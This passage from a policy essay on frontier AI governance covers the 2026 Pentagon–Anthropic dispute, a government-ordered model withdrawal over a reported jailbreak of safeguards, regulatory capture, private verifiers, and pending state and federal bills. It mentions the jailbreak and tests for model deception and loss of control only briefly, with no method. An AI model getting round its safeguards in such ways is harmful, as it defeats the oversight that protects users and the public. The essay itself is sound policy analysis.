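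The designation does badly on the five questions. It singled out one company, which had no hearing beforehand, and the memorandum giving the reasons came after Trump's and Hegseth's public announcements. Anthropic knew what the Pentagon wanted, but the demand came from a secretary's instruction, not a statute. Courts did review the decision. In March, Lin suspended the government's measures, calling it an "Orwellian notion" to brand a company a saboteur for disagreeing (Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*). In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, weighing it against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

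As of late November, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling blocked the wider bans. The request for a rehearing was pending. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

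### Whether the refusal was undemocratic

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, made the best-known democratic case against Anthropic. He asked whether "our elected leaders, or corporate executives" should regulate the military. He argued that even a harmless-sounding term such as "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, and that those decisions belong to the government.

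Luckey is right that elected leaders should make those decisions. But a condition of sale doesn't stop them from doing so, because they can reject it and buy from someone else. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth cut Anthropic off. The Pentagon could also have simply ended the contract, and Anthropic had offered to help it change suppliers. Wiblin, a podcast host who has long supported AI regulation, accepts that a military may reasonably prefer a supplier with fewer scruples. He objects to punishing Anthropic, because being free to refuse work you think is wrong is part of living in a democracy.

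Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans favoured letting AI companies restrict military use of AI as favoured letting the military use it as it wants. The poll makes it harder for Hegseth to claim that he spoke for the American people, though it doesn't give Anthropic any authority over the armed forces.

The investor Marc Andreessen made the other charge, that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin replies that someone may support letting a fire chief close streets for safety and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes. Likewise, someone can support a statute that makes all developers test their models without supporting an order that punishes one developer over a contract.

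Andreessen's charge does identify a risk for advocates of a mandate. On 10 June, Amodei proposed giving the government the power to block dangerous models. The officials who would have used that power had tried to ruin his company in February. He can consistently want the power to exist only if he would accept people who dislike him holding it.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought the refusal was more naive than undemocratic. If AI is as powerful as Amodei says, Thompson argued, no government will let a private company control it, so Anthropic had to submit or be destroyed. This may be a good prediction, but it does not show that destroying the company would be justified. Wiblin observes that the argument also fits the facts poorly, because a government that feared private control of AI would have proposed rules for every developer. This one instead punished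 the developer that had warned it most about the danger.

### Refusing to sell and refusing to obey

Declining a government contract is different from disobeying a law, because a company that declines leaves the buyer in the same position as before, while one that disobeys claims an exemption from rules that bind everyone else. Anthropic declined the Pentagon's terms in February, but when the Commerce Department ordered it in June to cut off access to two models, it complied while saying publicly that the order was a mistake. A developer can decline contracts and still be accountable to the public, because accountability requires it to obey valid rules and take any objections to court, but not to sell whatever the government wants to buy.

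The distinction weakens when the buyer has no other supplier. The supplier's conditions then work more like rules, and the supplier comes closer to dominating its customer. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company may decline the government's business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

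Germany had this problem in 2022, when it wanted to send Ukraine ammunition for Gepard anti-aircraft guns. The ammunition came from Switzerland, which refused permission because its neutrality laws forbade passing it on to a country at war. Germany paid a German manufacturer to start a new production line, which took until the following year. Switzerland had done nothing improper, and Germany had known the terms when it bought the ammunition, but the delay still mattered to Ukrainians under attack.

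The government's dependence on Claude was moderate in February. Trump gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to replace it, which suggests that switching was inconvenient but possible. By April, news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. An equivalent from another company may have been harder to find.

A supplier that is hard to replace can reasonably owe its customers more than other suppliers do. It might have to give long notice before leaving, help with the transition and prove that it cannot switch off a model remotely. A presidential memorandum of 5 June moved in this direction. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, it requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend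 on without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses Michael's fear of sudden failure in wartime, and it applies to every supplier.

None of these duties would require Anthropic to accept every use. If the country couldn't do without a particular model, Congress could require the developer to supply it for fair payment, with a court to hear objections. The president has less freedom to do this alone. During the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that troops needed the steel. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Steel was much harder to replace in 1952 than Claude was in February 2026, and even then the government's dependence on its suppliers didn't allow the president to act without a law.

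### The voluntary review and the June withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order describes the arrangement as voluntary and creates no licensing requirement. The president could not have made it compulsory alone. According to an analysis in Just Security, a binding permit system would need authority from an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or from a new act of Congress.

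Ten days later the Commerce Department used its existing power under export control law to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. It said the government believed someone had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and the danger no greater than with models already on sale. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order by raising concerns with the White House. Customers regained access on 1 July.

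Observers wondered whether the government was still punishing Anthropic or had adopted a policy for the whole industry. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from news about OpenAI that the policy was industry-wide. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. It added that letting the government decide who gets access should not become "the long-term default" (RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). The pressure on OpenAI makes a vendetta against Anthropic a less likely explanation for the government's actions in June, though the February dispute gave Anthropic good reason to suspect one.

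In October, *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis (Conner, 2026), called the result a de facto licensing system. Whether that description fits depends on what happens to a developer that goes ahead without permission. No statute penalises it, but *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that industry executives thought it would be risky to skip the review, particularly if a safety problem came to light later. They had just watched the government take two models off the market. Conner also notes that because the administration has not published the framework, outsiders do not know basic things such as which models it covers and whether a developer may share a model with foreign governments.

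*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that officials had begun choosing which organisations could use the newest models, although a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. A defender of the government's role can argue that someone has to choose. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided by themselves who received their most powerful hacking tools, and a government knows more than they do about which banks and power stations are under attack. Officials who learn of a dangerous flaw also can't wait for Congress to pass a bill.

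These are good arguments for giving a public authority such powers, but they don't justify using those powers without published rules. A developer that wants to comply with the framework can see its requirements only if officials share them. The developer also has little recourse against a directive like the one of 12 June, because Congress exempted most decisions under the export control statute from the ordinary procedure for challenging agencies in court. Foreign customers had even less recourse, since they lost access overnight under an order from a government they don't elect.

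Secret or vague standards also give officials something to bargain with. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that if government approval is all a developer needs to earn revenue, an administration can demand concessions in return. It might first ask for a safety fix and later for the developer's model to give friendlier answers about the president. A developer that agreed would have little reason to tell anyone.

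Some of the confusion was avoidable. In January 2025 Trump had revoked a Biden order under which the Commerce Department was to collect developers' results from tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. So when officials became alarmed about Fable, they had no regular source of such results and no rule stating how serious a flaw had to be. By the end of June, some in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation again, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

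### Regulatory capture

Officials can also misuse a mandate through regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a rule comes to serve the interests of the companies it governs. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth billions to a few firms, which will lobby hard for it, while each customer loses too little to fight it. Regulators also rely on the industry for information and often for their next job.

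American aviation is the standard example of this danger. Between 1950 and 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled airlines between states, and approved none. Flights within California, which the board did not control, cost about half as much as flights of similar length on the East Coast.

Critics such as Sacks fear the same in AI. Suppose that audits, tests and lawyers cost every regulated developer $30 million a year. That is 0.06% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 5% for a new rival with $600 million, just above California's main threshold. The rival may also wait longer for approval because it has fewer contacts in Washington.

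Supporters of regulation reply that the thresholds exempt most start-ups, and that a company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to test it. They also point out that large developers oppose many of the rules that would supposedly protect them. Finally, they argue that a rule isn't bad just because a company benefits from it. The economist Bruce Yandle noted in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because they could sell more.

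It is better to judge a rule by whom it burdens and whether the burden serves its stated purpose than by its supporters' motives. A duty to report serious hacking incidents puts little burden on a new company and protects the public. A requirement that auditors have ten years' experience with frontier models would fail this test, because only people from the established companies could qualify. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), similarly ask for evidence that a policy serves the industry against the public interest before anyone calls it capture. They also treat capture as a matter of degree and hold that careful design can reduce it.

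The White House framework shows that a voluntary scheme can also favour some firms. Ramkumar reports that it exempts American companies' open models, which anyone can download. It was most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. Supporters of the exemption can argue that America needs open models to compete with China's. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether the exemption came from considered policy or lobbying.

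The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to write rules in public and keep the thresholds under review. It is a much weaker reason for self-governance, because an industry that writes its own rules already has the control that capture would give it.

### A forum outside government and industry

If companies protect their profits and governments abuse their power, a third party could judge both. A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board proposes this in Just Security, citing the conduct of governments as well as companies. Gabon, for example, suspended Facebook and TikTok over alleged false information and cyberbullying.

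The proposal combines oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users. A board would make binding decisions about a company and issue guidance before harm occurs. Its members would choose new members from open worldwide nominations. The board could draw on a fund that the whole industry pays into, rather than rely on one company as Meta's board does.

Such a board could have been useful in the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth and Amodei disagreed about whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Independent specialists with suitable clearances could have examined that question and published the findings that were safe to release. A board could also examine how a developer treats foreign users, whom no American regulator represents.

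The board would answer "only to the public interest", but in Bovens's terms an actor must answer to a person or body. The public interest is neither, so it can't question or dismiss the board's members. Members who choose their own successors could drift towards their profession's opinions, and the public couldn't replace them. Moving the decisions from a company's directors to a few distinguished lawyers would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would give people exposed to AI's risks no more control.

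Judges are unelected but still subject to checks. Legislatures create courts and can amend the laws that judges apply, higher courts correct lower ones, and a judge who takes bribes can go to prison. Defenders of an unelected oversight board could compare its members to judges, but the board would need similar checks, such as fixed terms, published reasons, outside audits and a way to remove members for misconduct.

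An independent forum would also need a source of power. If the power comes from a contract, companies can decline to sign or keep the right to change the rules, as Meta did, and no contract between companies would have bound the Pentagon in either case. If it comes from a statute, the forum depends on the state it is supposed to be independent of, though perhaps no more than a court does. The forum is therefore more promising as an additional critic than as a replacement for public authority. As a critic, it could investigate and publish when both sides would prefer silence.

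### What would make a mandate safer

Self-governance gave Anthropic little protection in 2026. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, but officials used procurement and export laws to pressure the company. A government that buys from developers, controls their exports and can prosecute them has many ways to pressure them without an AI statute. Courts may also have less basis for restraining the government when no statute defines what it may demand.

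Yet a careless mandate could make things worse. Cutting off a supplier attracts judicial scrutiny and press coverage, whereas a licensing office could delay a disfavoured company's model every few months and call it routine. According to Just Security, Adam Thierer, the advocate of permissionless innovation, condemned the government's action but also thought Anthropic had helped bring on the June withdrawal by "inviting far-reaching controls of frontier models". A new statute would add to officials' power if they could still use procurement or export law to block models. It should therefore set out the grounds for blocking a model and stop officials from using those laws to get round them.

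Free-speech law offers a model for the procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. It held that a censor must either approve a film quickly or go to court and prove that it is unlawful. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of model weights should include First Amendment protections, even though nobody knows yet whether weights count as speech. Congress could let officials block a model immediately in an emergency, but make the order lapse after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it. The June withdrawal lasted 19 days, so under this rule the government would have had to show a judge its evidence about the jailbreak or let Fable return sooner.

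Other safeguards concern who holds the power and how far it goes:

- The agency that judges whether a model is safe should be separate from the departments that buy AI, so that a dispute over a contract can't hold up a release.
- Officials should publish every order and the reasons for it, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.
- The agency should be able to demand information and stop a dangerous release, but not tell a developer what its model must say or whom it must serve.
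- A company that challenges an order should have legal protection against losing unrelated government business.

Separating the agency from the president is difficult in the United States, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. Courts and publicity would therefore have to do more to prevent misuse. Neither they nor a company's safety framework would stop a government that ignored judges.

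The danger of misuse is also a reason to treat some obligations differently from others. If a hostile official misuses a duty to publish test results, the company loses some time and perhaps some secrets, but if he misuses a power to block releases, the company may go out of business. Legislators who distrust the government can therefore support disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection now, and insist on stronger safeguards before they give anyone the power to block releases.

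## Ways of dividing the task between developers, private overseers and government

Legislators who distrust both developers and officials can split the five powers rather than give them all to either group. Most of the proposals now before them do this, and the same disagreement would end differently under each proposal.

Suppose the limit on biological risk is that no released model may make an amateur more than five times as likely to succeed in making a pathogen. An outside tester finds that a developer's new model makes success ten times as likely. The developer thinks the test was unrealistic and wants to release the model anyway. What happens next depends on who set the limit at five, who sees the tester's report, who decides whether the tester is right, who can stop the release and who could raise the limit to fifteen.

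### Rules that developers write and the law enforces

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described enforced self-regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each company writes safety rules for its own operations, which it knows better than any official, and a regulator either approves them or sends them back as too lax. An internal compliance group checks that staff follow the rules, and its head must tell the regulator if managers overrule it. A company that breaks its own approved rules breaks the law. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to start with persuasion, then move to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence. They thought companies would listen to a polite regulator who could also impose harsher measures.

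California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, adopts about half of this. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including violations of the developer's own framework. But no official has to approve the framework, and in the example the developer chose the limit of five itself. It must publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose how far outsiders took part, but it can keep the tester's full report to itself. The attorney general can sue if the developer releases the model anyway, but it has probably broken no rule if it first raises its limit to fifteen and publishes the change with its reasons.

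New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Under that text, a court could have found a release unlawful regardless of the developer's framework. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

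Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, adds a yearly independent audit. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows its framework would notice a release that broke the limit of five, but would say less about whether that limit was too high.

The European Union's approach is closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter write their own frameworks, including the level of risk they consider acceptable. They send the framework, and a report on each model, to the EU's AI Office, and must normally bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused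 to sign but still has to obey the Act.

These European duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or recall a model. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, or 0.002%. The Commission can also challenge the limit, so a developer that raised it from five to fifteen just before a release would have to defend the change to officials with enforcement powers.

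A weakness of all these laws is that a developer that promises something precise is easier to punish than one that promises "appropriate safeguards". California makes developers describe their thresholds but does not make them give numbers, so a developer's lawyers may advise it to remove the number five from its framework. A regulator with the power to reject vague frameworks could prevent this, which is why the approval step in Ayres and Braithwaite's design matters.

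### Private verifiers with a public licence

Another way to use private expertise is to have independent private bodies, rather than developers or officials, do the testing. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, has developed this idea under the name "regulatory markets". In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that governments lack technical knowledge, while companies lack the public's authority to decide which risks are worth taking. They propose that the government define the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of biological risk. Independent verification organisations would then compete for licences to check whether developers achieve those outcomes. These organisations would design and run the tests, and the government could withdraw a licence if one lost its independence or its methods went out of date.

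In the example, the government would choose the number five, and the verifier would run the test and judge the result. The effect of withholding a certificate depends on the law. If developers need one to sell a model, the release stops. Under a bill introduced in Ohio, verification would only create a presumption in court that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. A developer could still release a model without a certificate, but it would not have that presumption if sued. Hadfield and Freedman expect added pressure from insurers, who could charge unverified developers more, and from large customers, who could refuse to buy from them.

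*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system of private oversight. Developers that join accept oversight by a private body that the government has authorised. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model cannot sue the developer in tort. Ball wants several such bodies to compete on cost, methods and technical standards. He argues that nobody yet knows which approach to overseeing AI works best, and that a central regulator would adapt too slowly to find out. His plan includes safeguards against bodies that compete by being lenient.

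Whether developers would accept demanding oversight in exchange for legal protection depends on what the protection is worth to them. In the earlier example, a firm worth $100 billion ran a 0.1% risk of causing $2 trillion in harm, and its expected liability was $100 million. A firm that cared only about money would give up at most that much for protection against this risk. If the private body required the $500 million safety measure, the firm would leave the scheme, even though the measure would prevent $1 billion of expected harm.

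Protection from ordinary lawsuits, such as those over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, could be worth much more to a developer and might persuade it to stay. But a developer can pay damages in full in cases of that size, so the public would give up liability where it works best. Ball can reply that future victims would also gain if developers took more care, and that a lawsuit comes too late for the people already hurt. The strength of that reply depends on the standard the private bodies apply.

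AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several versions of private oversight that state legislators have tried. California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from tort liability, but it failed in 2026. Connecticut enacted a pilot that lets a state department license up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has told a commission to study the idea.

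### Who chooses the referee

AI Frontiers objects that under most of these plans developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier that fails the model in the example may lose the developer's business to a rival with an easier test. Competition normally improves products because customers want good ones, but a developer buying certification may mainly want to pass.

There is good evidence that private auditors can favour the companies that hire them, and that legislators can reduce this. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, on 473 factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the existing rules, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid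 them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

The same changes would suit AI verifiers. A regulator could assign the tester and pay it from fees that all developers contribute. But the comparison is imperfect because Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, whereas half a dozen developers and a few verifiers would all know one another. A test of biological uplift is also much harder to recheck than a pollution reading, and a government would need its own experts to do it.

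AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to be strict that a hired verifier lacks. From the 1860s, American insurers that would have to pay for boiler explosions sent inspectors to check the boilers. In the example, the insurer would see the tester's report before deciding whether to cover the model. It might set no fixed limit on the increase in risk. It could instead charge more for a tenfold increase than for a fivefold one, and the developer could choose to pay.

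Hadfield and Freedman reply that insurers cannot price the risk until the law specifies who is liable for what, which only a government can do. Insurance also has the same problem with catastrophes as damages do. If the law required $10 billion of cover, halving a 0.1% risk of a disaster would save the insurer $5 million in expected payments, so it would have little reason to demand a $500 million safety measure. The requirement also wouldn't put more money at stake, because a firm worth $100 billion could already have paid the first $10 billion itself. It would, however, move part of the decision to the insurer, which gains nothing from an early release. Insurance is therefore a promising way to oversee the risks of hacking, fraud and injuries to users, but a poor way to prevent a pandemic.

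### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants the developers to fund a single overseer. He published his plan on 14 July 2026 and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that makes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The stockbrokers fund FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

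Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes a plan with two phases. At first, developers would voluntarily give the proposed watchdog their models up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", all models, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States. Independent members would hold a majority on the watchdog's board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

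In the example, the new body would choose the limit, run the test and judge the result in both phases. During the voluntary phase, the developer could decline to submit the model or ignore a bad result. During the mandatory phase, failing would keep the model out of the American market. If the companies have a say in deciding when the tests are good enough to become compulsory, they can keep the voluntary phase going indefinitely by finding fault with the tests. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked for a clear and precise timetable for the change to mandatory testing.

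The plan attracted unusually wide support. Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point, and David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was considering such a body under the SEC. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. But that power concerns securities, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before an AI body could keep a model off the market.

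FINRA's record is mixed. It suspends or bars hundreds of people from the industry in a typical year, but its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, studied the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted". It found at least 13 brokerages that deserved the label, but FINRA had not applied it to any.

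These complaints concern FINRA, which American law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join. Its history therefore offers little support for the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan. FINRA also has thousands of member firms, so it can anger one of them with little risk to its budget. An AI body with six equal funders would lose a sixth of its budget if one left.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think careful design could fix much of the conflict of interest that arises when developers fund their overseers. They compare a developer-funded overseer to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They propose paying for standards entirely with non-industry money, having developers fund shared testing tools, and giving the evaluations to institutions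 with a public purpose. Developers would commit both money and access to their models for several years, so that none could withdraw either after a bad result.

Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a report on how a model helps make a pathogen could be a national secret, unlike FINRA's files on stockbrokers. A body with early access to every leading model would also become a prime target for spies. They therefore want to settle in advance which findings the public sees, which only the developer sees and which the government classifies. In the example, the public might learn that the model was over the limit without learning how the tester found out.

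### Evaluation with and without the power to block

A government agency that evaluates AI models could make the final decision on their release or only give advice. OpenAI and Anthropic took different sides on this question in June 2026.

OpenAI's blueprint would require evaluation by the federal centre, CAISI, once the centre had enough staff and expertise, but CAISI could only give advice. In the example, the developer would still set its own limit in its published framework. CAISI would evaluate the model, confirm the tenfold increase and perhaps recommend stricter filters. The developer could then release the model, provided it published the findings and explained how it had responded.

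The blueprint states that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. But it leaves each release decision to the developer, and nothing in it would make it unlawful to release a model above a stated level of risk. One defence of this arrangement is that drivers also make their own decisions under public traffic laws, but those laws include a speed limit. A stronger defence is that it limits how officials can abuse their power, since an agency that can only publish its findings can embarrass a developer it dislikes but cannot hold back a model to extract a favour.

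The blueprint is stricter in other respects. Developers would face yearly independent audits, and assessors certified by CAISI would examine the models developers use internally, with special attention to AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI also opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability, a change from April, when it backed the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes.

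In his June essay, Amodei argues that the government should be able to block releases of frontier models, which he compares to airliners certified by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Either a government agency or private organisations under government inspection would test models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Officials would receive the test reports and could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or withdraw one already on sale. Amodei adds that the law must limit this power to the four dangers and protect developers from political favouritism.

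The history of the FAA supports his comparison, since flying on American airlines has become extremely safe under the agency's rules. But the FAA had delegated much of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and its officials did not fully understand a new flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had the authority to keep the plane on the ground, but it lacked information that the power to block alone would not have provided.

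### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson described it as representing the proposals Anthropic had made in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The two differ in ways that matter:

| | Amodei's essay and Anthropic's framework, June | Draft bill, October |
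|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Sources of risk covered | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control |
| Who can block | The government | A federal judge |
| Who tests | An agency, or private bodies that it authorises and inspects | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them |
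| State laws | Stay, unless Congress matches the rigour of Anthropic's proposal | Congress displaces some rules on disclosure and incident reporting |

*Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) is the source for the role of the judge, and Quartz (2026) is the source for Anthropic's June position on state laws.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for involving a judge, given how officials treated it in February and June. Officials would find such treatment harder if they had to show a judge evidence and a statute listed the grounds for blocking.

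The requirement that a risk be "imminent" is harder to defend. In the earlier example of biological risk, a tenfold increase in amateurs' chances raised the yearly chance of an attack by 0.9 percentage points, which added about 9,000 expected deaths a year. A judge could accept all these figures and still conclude that no disaster was imminent. The evaluator's duty to warn the Commerce Department within 72 hours also applies only to imminent risks, so officials might not hear of the result. Congress could leave the decision with a judge but drop the imminence requirement, for example by letting the court block a model that exceeded a published limit.

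Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Officials can currently use export controls, as they did in June. Those controls are a poor substitute for a safety law, but it would be a mistake to replace them with a power that hardly ever applies.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft bill put existing ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that nobody circulates an ideal bill, but he thought the draft showed which compromises Anthropic would accept. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill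 after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft, including the wording on state laws, which the company called "not precise enough".

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with an essay setting out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Amodei (2026) writes in the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". The draft bill would have required developers to hold a model back only in the most extreme cases.

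### The bills in Congress

On 16 September, a month before the leak, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations, ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the leaders of the Senate. They wanted "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory safety standards, and independent bodies to carry out compulsory audits. They cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and whistleblowers' accounts as proof that voluntary transparency was not enough.

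The letter is more about who sets the standard than who runs the tests. Its signatories could accept private verifiers, as long as a public authority set the limit of five. They did not ask for a licence before every release. But California's law and OpenAI's blueprint would not satisfy them, because both let the developer set the limit.

The bill furthest along in the House is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The duties it imposes grow with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would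 require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the audits.

In the example, a verifier under the FRONTIER Act would report the tenfold increase, and the government could block the model if officials judged it dangerous. But the bill contains no binding federal safety standard, so the developer could not know beforehand whether a tenfold increase was too much. Under the SAFE AI draft, the government would have set that standard in advance, and under the MONITOR Act, the developer could not release the model without approval.

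Senators on the Commerce Committee spent September negotiating a different bill. Their draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, and it would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A statutory duty of care could also help settle whether a developer owes strangers any care, which courts are now considering in the shooting cases. OpenAI supported the talks. Anthropic, many Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

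The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). A week later, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published her own principles, which gave the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. Stanton reports that their leaders have joined the calls for AI legislation, but that the White House may be unreceptive. Trump could veto a bill he disliked, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. The next Congress may therefore find it easier to require disclosure and audits, which many Republicans and most developers accept, than to create a power to block releases.

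### Which level of government decides

People who agree that a public authority should choose the limit still disagree about which authority. A federal law can displace, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. Suppose Congress allowed a tenfold increase in biological risk and Illinois allowed only a fivefold one. The model in the example could not be sold in Illinois if the federal law only set a minimum standard that states could tighten, but it could be sold everywhere if the federal law preempted state law.

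OpenAI's blueprint proposes "reverse federalism", in which states would try out rules first, Congress would adopt the ones that work, and the federal law would then replace state laws on the same catastrophic risks. States would keep their powers over matters such as child safety and electricity. OpenAI argues that risks such as pandemics are national or international, so one national rule fits them better than several state ones.

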